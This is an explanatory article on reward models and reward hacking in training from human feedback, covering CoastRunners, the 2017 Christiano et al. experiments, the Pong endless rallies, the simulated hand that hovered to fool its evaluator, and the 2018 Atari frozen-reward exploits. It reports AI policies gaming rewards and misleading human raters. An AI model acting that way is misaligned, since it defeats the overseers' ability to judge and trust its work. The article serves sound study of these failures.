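# Reward models and reward hacking in training from human feedback, from the 2017 robot and Atari experiments to current language models

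## Learning a goal from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write as a formula. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to earn a high score from it. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and AI companies have since used altered versions of it to train language models. Its weakness has always been that the score can go up while the behaviour gets worse.

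The method builds on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The system observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts it so that actions with a high total reward become more frequent. Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on training. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and the word also refers to the system being trained. A game-playing policy chooses joystick moves. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action, so the policy assigns a probability to each possible answer.

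### The boat that did not finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, shows how this can go wrong with a policy trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

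The policy found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

The points were a *proxy reward*, the number the policy is trained on. Racing well was the *true reward*, the quality that number stands in for. The algorithm worked. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that such a result is a good sign for someone who only wants to test algorithms, since the policy found a new way to reach the stated objective. It is a problem for someone who wants the race run. They add that better algorithms make it more important to choose the reward carefully, because a weak algorithm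 may miss the intricate exploit and learn behavior closer to what was intended.

The CoastRunners reward might be easy to fix by giving points for progress along the track, but rewards for other tasks are harder to get right. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues collected, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the block. A fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. Even in a task this simple, a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

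### Asking people instead

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have kept the boat from circling. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made a more general case for human feedback, using the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function, but a person can recognise the right behaviour when they see it. A robot can also learn from demonstrations, but only where a person can perform the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed robot whose body is very unlike their own.

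A person also cannot give the rewards live, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and somebody would have to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a limited number of human judgements, fitted a reward model to them, and used the model to score everything else. This makes the method practical, but it also means that the policy trains against a prediction of what people would have chosen.

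The idea of modelling human approval was by then several years old. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch a program play Tetris and send it numerical signals of approval or disapproval. The program fitted a model to those signals and chose the moves with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. But numerical signals depend on the trainer's own standard. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) suspected, but had not tested, that trainers expect more as a program improves, so the same move earns less praise later in training.

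Comparisons avoid much of the trouble because the rater sees both options at once, so any shift in the rater's standard applies to both. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. Liu, Shi and Sun note that, for text, choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or far better.

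Several groups had learned from comparisons before 2017. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed a simulated expert pairs of short runs from the same starting state and asked which came closer to the target behaviour. The expert was a program with a known target policy. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, ranked each new run against the best one so far. A couple of dozen rankings produced a competent policy on two small test problems, a car that must climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, ordered the forms of human input by the expertise they require. Setting a reward for every situation requires the most, followed by demonstrating the task, correcting the system's attempt, and ranking two attempts. They also allowed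 for rater mistakes, which are more likely when the two options are closer in quality. All of this work relied on small problems or hand-coded features, and the 2017 experiments replaced both the features and the simple reward functions with deep neural networks.

### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet a reward. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other:

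$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of A and B. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of two points raises it to 88%. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a gap of five gives more than 99%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

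Fitting a reward model starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the network's scores until the probabilities predicted by this formula match those choices as closely as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the option the rater picked. If the network scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

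Only differences matter. Add a constant $c$ to every score and it cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r_A+c}}{e^{r_A+c}+e^{r_B+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{r_A}}{e^{c}\,(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 3 and 2 predict a 73% preference for the first answer, and so do scores of 103 and 102. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, and researchers have to choose a zero point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift each reward model's scores so that the policy's average score before training is zero. When raters only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the predictions either. A higher score on one question than on another is therefore no evidence that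 the first answer was better.

The formula also assumes that a single scale can account for everyone's choices. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, it predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, but real raters' choices may not match that prediction. A 73% preference for A over B also produces the same scores whether every rater finds the choice close or 73% of them firmly prefer A and the rest just as firmly prefer B.

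### How far the policy has moved

Once a reward model exists, the policy can be trained to raise its score, and it helps to know how far this training has moved the policy. For language models, the starting point is the *reference model*, typically one already trained to imitate answers written by people. The usual measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible output, this measure takes the logarithm of the output's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by how often the trained policy produces that output. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

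Suppose that only two answers are possible, yes and no. The reference model gives each of them half the time, and the trained policy answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368\ \text{nats}.$$

A policy that has not changed has a KL divergence of 0 from the reference model. If the reference model had answered yes only once in a thousand times, a policy that answers yes half the time would have a divergence of 2.76 nats. Making a rare output common produces a large divergence, which is part of why the measure is useful. As Liu and colleagues explain, RLHF commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

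*Best-of-n sampling* uses a reward model without training the policy any further. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top answer. This still changes the distribution of answers the user sees, since those the reward model rates highly appear more often. Gao and colleagues put the change at about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

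### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Gao and colleagues use *over-optimisation* to mean optimising a policy against a learned reward model so hard that the true objective suffers. The term describes a pattern in which the true reward rises at first and later falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. They connect it with Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which covers several distinct mechanisms.

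*Reward hacking* is behaviour that gets a high reward by means the designers did not intend. It can happen without a reward model or a human rater, as when the CoastRunners boat exploited the game's score. It can also happen without a fall in the true reward, since a policy that finds the lagoon early may never have raced well. Conversely, the true reward can fall because of many slight errors, such as answers a little too long or a little too confident, with no single trick for an investigator to identify. Stopping training early helps when the true reward falls late in training, but not when the policy found an exploit in the first hour.

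*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) formally defines reward hacking. It calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If the policy may randomise its actions in any way, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward can meet this condition only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives training nothing to optimise. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the choice is limited to a finite set of policies.

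Authors use the terms for reward hacking loosely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list over-optimisation, specification gaming and reward tampering among its "synonymous or closely related" names. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, then lists it a few lines later as one of six types of reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a more practical distinction between a flawed reward, which needs replacing, and a faulty environment, which needs bug fixes or added constraints, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

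### Two gaps

A reward model can lead a policy astray in two ways. The first is the *modelling gap*, the difference between the reward model's scores and the choices people would make if asked. The network has to extrapolate from a limited number of comparisons. OpenAI warned in 2016 that a reward computed by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal.

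The *judgement gap* is the difference between what people choose and what is actually good. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp. A reward model that scored the hovering highly would have correctly predicted the evaluator's mistaken judgement.

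More feedback helps with the modelling gap if people compare the outputs that the reward model overrates, because their choices correct the model. But more feedback can make the judgement gap worse, because each new comparison from the same camera angle rewards the hovering again. Adding a second camera would help more than collecting more labels. The modelling gap is also easier to notice, since people dislike the output of a policy that exploits it as soon as they look at it. If a policy exploits the judgement gap, people keep approving of its output, so their ratings don't reveal the problem.

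## The 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested their method mostly on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the policy. They used that function as the true reward to measure how well a policy trained on people's choices did the original task. Eight of the tasks involved robots simulated in MuJoCo, a program that models the physics of moving bodies, and seven were Atari games.

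### Three processes running at once

The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts. A person watches pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and chooses between them, and a separate process keeps refitting the reward model to those choices. These processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps training while the person compares clips.

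The reward changes while the policy is learning from it, so Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with a changing reward. These methods directly adjust the probabilities of the policy's actions. For the robots, the team used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO relies on that limit to keep the policy exploring, but the policy may explore too little when the reward changes, so they retuned a small bonus for varied actions. For Atari, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C).

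Clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and about 1.7 seconds, or 25 time steps, in Atari. Raters could answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded "can't tell" answers. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had compared runs from the same starting state, but here the two clips almost always began in different situations, which makes a choice harder to interpret. Raters had written instructions to ignore how the policy had reached the clip's starting point, including how many lives it had left, and to judge only what happened in the clip. They also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before starting.

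### From one choice to a reward at every step

The policy needs a reward at every time step, but the rater judges a whole clip. The reward model therefore scores each step, and the method adds up the scores. Write $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ for the model's score of the observation and action at step $t$. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the two sums:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

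Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips. The loss adds up the model's errors over all the comparisons in the database $D$:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{D}\left[\mu_1\ln \hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\ln \hat P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\right]$$

The weights $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the rater's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the rater chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the rater chose the second, and one half each if the rater declared a tie.

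In a simplified example with three-step clips, the model scores the steps of clip A at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9, and those of clip B at 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1, for a total of 0.4. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 82%, that the rater will choose A. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chooses A, 1.70 if the rater chooses B, and 0.95 for a tie.

If the rater chose B, training would raise all three of B's step scores by the same amount and lower all three of A's, because the loss depends only on the sums. A single answer doesn't show which moment decided the comparison, so the network has to learn that from many answers. In a shooting game, a hit on an enemy ship appears mostly in the chosen clips, while idle movement appears in chosen and rejected clips alike, so the hit gets a higher score. In Atari, the network scores the last four frames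 together, which lets it detect motion.

### Additions to the basic method

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward predictors instead of one, one of several changes that had helped in early experiments. Each predictor was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They normalised each predictor's output separately, then averaged the three to get the reward. The predictors should roughly agree where there is enough data to determine the reward, so their disagreement gives a rough measure of what the reward model hasn't learned.

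The method used disagreement among the reward predictors to choose which pairs of clips the rater would compare. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, all from the policy's latest behaviour. Each predictor estimated the probability that the rater would prefer the first clip in each pair, and the rater saw the pairs on which these probabilities varied most. A pair with predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% would go to the rater before a pair on which all three predictors gave 70%. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how much each answer would teach the model.

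Raters also press the wrong key sometimes, however obvious the choice. The plain formula makes no allowance for this, since a large enough gap in scores pushes the predicted probability almost to 100%. The method therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random:

$$\hat P_{\text{adjusted}} = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

This adjustment keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. Suppose the model scores one clip eight points above the other and the rater picks the lower one. The loss is 8 without the adjustment and just under 3 with it, so a single mistake by a rater distorts the model less.

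Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so the method shifted the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero. It also rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation.

A network can also memorise a few hundred answers instead of learning what they have in common. To guard against this, the method held out 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, for each predictor. It penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. In some tasks it also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

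Questions were also more frequent early in training. A quarter of the robot comparisons, and the first 500 in Atari, showed an untrained policy acting at random. The rate of questions then fell steadily, halving after 2 million frames in the robot tasks and 5 million in Atari. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward from the start and left some labels for situations it would reach only later. In Atari, the reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight.

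### Hiding the goal from the policy

Even with the reward function hidden, the end of an episode could reveal information about the task. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. A policy that receives a positive reward at each step can then learn to stay upright without help from the rater, because falling stops the reward. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and instead added a penalty for falling to the true reward, which the policy could learn about only through the labels. In Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the policy, so it experienced one continuous game.

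The researchers also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, since a reward model could have learned to read it. They covered the speedometer in the driving game Enduro and the count of enemy ships in the shooting game BeamRider.

The standard reward functions for the robot tasks penalise large torques, meaning strong turning forces at the joints. A person watching a video can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. This helped the raters, because the true reward no longer depended on torque.

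### Results on the robot tasks

For each robot task, human raters answered 700 queries. Christiano and colleagues compared the resulting policies with others trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, which came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

With 700 labels the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, although results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic labels the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from, because it rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. The scale of the rewards or the bonus for varied actions might also explain the difference. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones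 to equally efficient.

Human labels clearly worked better than synthetic ones on the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot. Raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their preferences guided training better than the hand-written reward's bonus for staying upright.

The human results come from a single run per task, while the other curves average five. Because the method's results varied so much, one run is weak evidence that people did better or worse than the program on any particular task. On two of the eight tasks, a researcher gave the labels instead of a contractor. The raters also followed quite exact criteria. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. The robot benchmarks therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal someone has already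 put into words.

### Results on Atari

The Atari policies learned from 5,500 human queries per game. As before, the results for human labels come from one run, and the others are averages of three. Matching policies trained on the true reward was harder in Atari than in the robot tasks. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to their performance. On Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic labels brought the policy near that level more slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, synthetic labels never reached that level, though the policies improved a good deal and often passed the first level of SpaceInvaders.

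On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, judged the same run inconsistently with one another, and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

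On Qbert, where the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, the policy trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because the short clips were too confusing to judge. On Enduro, the policy trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward with the same family of algorithm. The game rewards the player for overtaking cars, which a policy acting at random rarely does, so it gets little to learn from. Raters tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy a signal much earlier. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the experiments, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called the Enduro result superhuman and wrote that the method "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

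On Ant and Enduro, agents trained on the raters' judgments did better than agents trained on the true reward because those judgments departed from it. The raters recognized behavior that leads to success as well as success itself. A program that only compares the scores of two Enduro clips can't tell which is better when neither shows the agent overtaking a car.

Collecting the labels took little time or money. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little to gain from cutting the number of labels much further. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make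 future AI machines safer* that the results were limited to very simple environments.

### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks, but they designed it to train behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. They used 900 queries and less than an hour of human time to train the Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. With 800 queries, they trained Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they trained an Enduro policy to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for much of the game, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

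According to OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The evaluator saw about 1% of this, in 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips that total 45 minutes. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied backward rotation by a factor that depended on height, joint movement and backward sliding. Training on this reward also produced a backflip, but OpenAI judged it much less elegant.

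The three behaviours are the most persuasive demonstration in the 2017 work, but also the hardest to measure, because there was no true reward to check the policy against. The evidence consists of videos. The researchers labelled all three behaviours themselves, and they knew both the method and the result they wanted.

### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out what each contributed. All these tests used synthetic labels, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per Atari game.

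Choosing queries by disagreement between predictors did not reliably help, and on some tasks it produced a worse policy than choosing them at random. In early experiments with *learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction on GitHub, random selection also seemed to give a better chance of success. One explanation given there is that the pairs on which predictors disagree most may be strange, which leaves fewer queries for ordinary situations.

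Christiano and colleagues found that judging clips worked much better than judging single frames, though they compared the two only on the robots. A longer clip gave the reward model more information per question but less per frame. Making clips shorter than one or two seconds saved the rater hardly any time.

The researchers then trained the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip instead of a choice between clips. An exact number carries far more information than a choice, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Rewards in those tasks varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict, and comparisons avoided most of that problem. On Atari, where the researchers had already reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

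The GitHub reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, left out many of the additions. It used one predictor, random queries, a constant rate of questions and no allowance for random answers. It still trained Pong on synthetic labels and, on human labels, the version of Enduro in which the car stays level with other cars, although a time limit kept the weather in Enduro from changing. Such tasks may not need a very capable reward model. The Enduro user gave enough answers to cover nearly every position of the car on the track, so the network might have done well by memorising examples.

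### Endless rallies in Pong

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training, fitted the reward model to them, and trained the policy on that model without collecting any more. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

The labels came from early play, when an untrained policy misses the ball far more often than it gets the ball past its opponent. Clips of that play can teach a reward model that losing a point is bad, but they teach it little about winning one. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy moving on to situations that the early labels don't cover, with a reward model that has captured only part of the true reward. A policy that never misses then gets full reward from the model, even if it never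 wins a point.

Leike and colleagues call the rallies reward hacking and put more weight on overestimates. Once feedback stops, the reward model has to estimate the value of situations that nobody has judged, and the policy learns to seek out those it overestimates. These accounts are compatible. In the GitHub reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, the learned Pong reward seemed to include a small bonus each time the policy hit the ball, even though the labels followed the real score. This bonus helps early in training, but it would favour rallies over points if the model undervalued winning a point.

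The rallies are a clear case of the modelling gap. A program, not a human rater, produced the labels by comparing true rewards, so every label was correct. The reward model still went wrong in situations those labels didn't cover.

Collecting new comparisons during training, known as online feedback, can correct this, since a rater who sees a rally beside a winning shot will choose the winning shot. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give the ability to spot and correct exploits as a main reason for keeping people involved throughout training. Online feedback works best on behaviour that the reward model scores too high, because the policy learns to produce that behaviour and raters then see it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that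 behaviour scored too low gradually disappears from the clips, so raters can't correct its score.

A good policy also does not prove that the reward model has learned the task. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on synthetic labels in much the same way as the 2017 work. They then froze each model and used it to train a new policy from scratch, as researchers had done with Atari games in 2018. On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions while keeping the number of questions the same. With more training, the original policy did better but the new policies did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons then showed mostly good running, so the reward model gave little useful guidance to a new policy that could not yet run.

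McKinney and colleagues' work also suggests that averaging several predictors has a benefit the 2017 tests could not have detected. They used a small simulated world with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in one of them. Averaging five predictors made hardly any difference to the original policy. But some of the new policies earned almost no true reward when trained with a single predictor, while all of those trained with five did at least as well as the original policy. A single network sometimes gave a high score to a place it had rarely seen, and averaging tended to shrink such errors.

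### The apparent grasp

The same project produced the simulated hand that fooled its evaluator by hovering in front of an object. Krakovna and colleagues credit the example to the 2017 paper, but it is described in OpenAI's post, not the paper. OpenAI did not report how many labels or runs the experiment used, so the example shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

Online feedback prevents the rallies in Pong, but it doesn't prevent this failure, which is a case of the judgement gap. Casper and colleagues trace the failure to missing information. Raters saw a flat image of a three-dimensional task, so a real grasp and a false one could look identical. A reward model trained on comparisons of such images can't learn the difference, however many comparisons it gets. In the robot benchmarks, the researchers avoided this problem by removing torque, which raters couldn't see, from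 the true reward. They couldn't do the same for the grasping task, because the reward had to depend on whether the gripper held the object.

OpenAI left the learning algorithm unchanged and fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

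## Frozen and updated reward models in Atari and robotics

The endless rallies in Pong came from a reward model fitted only to early play, so they didn't show whether a model trained on comparisons from a whole run would be safe to reuse. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 work, tested this by training new policies from scratch on reward models that came from successful runs and were no longer updated. In three of nine Atari games, the new policies drove the predicted reward up while their game scores collapsed.

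### Starting from demonstrations

The 2018 work was mainly meant to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An untrained policy plays at random and reaches little of the game, so the rater sees little difference between its clips. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. Someone who knows the game can instead demonstrate to the policy where to go.

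An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the policy first learned to imitate them. The policy then played the game, and a rater compared 500 pairs of clips of its play. After fitting a reward model to these comparisons, the team trained the policy for 50 million steps in rounds of 100,000, adding comparisons and refitting the reward model along the way. Clips lasted 25 steps, as in 2017. A full run used 6,800 labels, and shorter schedules used a half, a quarter or a sixth of that. A program with access to the game score supplied most of the labels, but contractors supplied them in some runs.

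The learning algorithm was also different. Ibarz and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward that follows each possible action. The policy usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A DQN learns from a store of past experience, where old rewards could come from an outdated reward model. They therefore stored no rewards and used the current reward model to score each batch of experience when the algorithm drew it.

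In one version, a program also generated labels from the demonstrations. It paired each clip from the first 500 comparisons with a random clip of the expert's play and marked the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 labels without taking any more of the raters' time.

### Results on nine games

Six of the games came from the 2017 tests. The team added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because it is hard for a policy to do well in them without demonstrations. The table gives average scores for the expert, for policies trained with 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic ones, and for policies trained with the same demonstrations and the real game score.

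| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Real game score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

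The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the labels covered less than 1% of the policy's experience, while the real score was available at every step.

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but the expert they compared against played neither game well. The expert lost at Pong by eight points on average, and they describe the expert's play in Enduro as relatively poor. The average score in Breakout was also above the expert's, but results varied widely and they don't claim superhuman play there.

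Adding comparisons to demonstrations usually worked better than imitation alone. The abstract gives the number of games where it did as seven, but the results section lists only Private Eye as an exception. In that game, adding comparisons made the policy much worse than imitation alone unless the automatic labels were included. Points are rare in Private Eye, so in many pairs neither clip earns any, and the program can only label the pair a tie. The automatic labels at least trained the reward model to favour play that looked like the expert's.

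Without demonstrations, the policy made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge. In Qbert, training with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels worked better than training with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Enduro, demonstrations made the policy worse because it imitated a weak player.

The low Seaquest score has another cause. The player's submarine has to surface, and the policy never learned to do so. As in 2017, the researchers hid the end of each game and replaced it with a penalty. That penalty was smaller than the reward the policy could earn by staying down and using the extra time to shoot enemies.

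### Comparing the learned reward with the score

A poor game score can have several causes. The reward model may have failed to fit the labels, or the policy may have failed to maximise the learned reward. Human raters may also have pressed the wrong key or wanted something other than points. To separate these causes, Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted reward against the real score for trained policies, over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000. With a perfect reward model, every point would fall on a straight line.

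Reward models trained on synthetic labels generally followed the score well, especially over 1,000 steps, but they predicted the size of rewards less accurately. A comparison between clips worth 10 and 11 points produces the same label as one between clips worth 10 and 100, so the model can learn the difference only if other comparisons link the values in between.

A reward model can predict individual choices badly and still be useful, as in Enduro. The model's loss there was more than four times the lowest achievable value, because the program that compared clips always picked a winner, even when two clips differed by a single point. The model missed these differences but learned that crashes lower the score, and the policy played well.

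With human labels, the learned reward matched the game score poorly in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Raters of Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

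Raters also preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Rewarding progress had helped in the 2017 Enduro test, but in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments it created what they call "reward pits", where the policy kept repeating unproductive behaviour. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider.

### Training a new policy on a frozen model

For the freezing experiment, the team took the reward model from the best full-schedule run of each game and trained new policies on it without updating it further. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than those trained alongside their reward model, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

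Jan Leike, one of the researchers, described an exploit of this kind in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). In Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders. The policy stood very close to a spider, started to fire and then turned away, so the shot missed. The reward model still gave a reward because the scene looked like one in which a shot was about to hit. The spider survived, so the policy could repeat the exploit.

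The comparison plots help to explain this. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues list Hero among the games where the learned reward matched the score well over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over short stretches, which Ibarz and colleagues say makes a model exploitable wherever a policy can take advantage of badly timed rewards. Rewarding a shot slightly before it lands does no harm if the policy always completes the shot. The plots used the behaviour of policies that had already trained successfully, so they showed little about the exploits a different policy might find.

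The 2018 method dropped the averaging of several predictors and used a single network, which may also have made the problem worse. McKinney and colleagues later found that averaging could protect new policies from a reward model's isolated errors. Nobody reran the Atari experiment with averaging, so how much it would have helped is unknown.

### Why continued feedback worked in Atari

When raters keep giving feedback during training, they can see the policy repeating an exploit and choose behavior that doesn't use it. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the game score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Developers update reward models between rounds of language-model training for the same reason.

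This works faster when the exploit is more common. The team scheduled roughly 50 new labels per round at the start and about five at the end. If an exploit fills 10% of the policy's play, about 18% of random pairs will compare it with something else, so even late in training the rater judges it about once a round. If it fills only 0.1%, such a pair comes up about once in 500 comparisons, which at the final rate means once in 100 rounds, or a fifth of the whole run.

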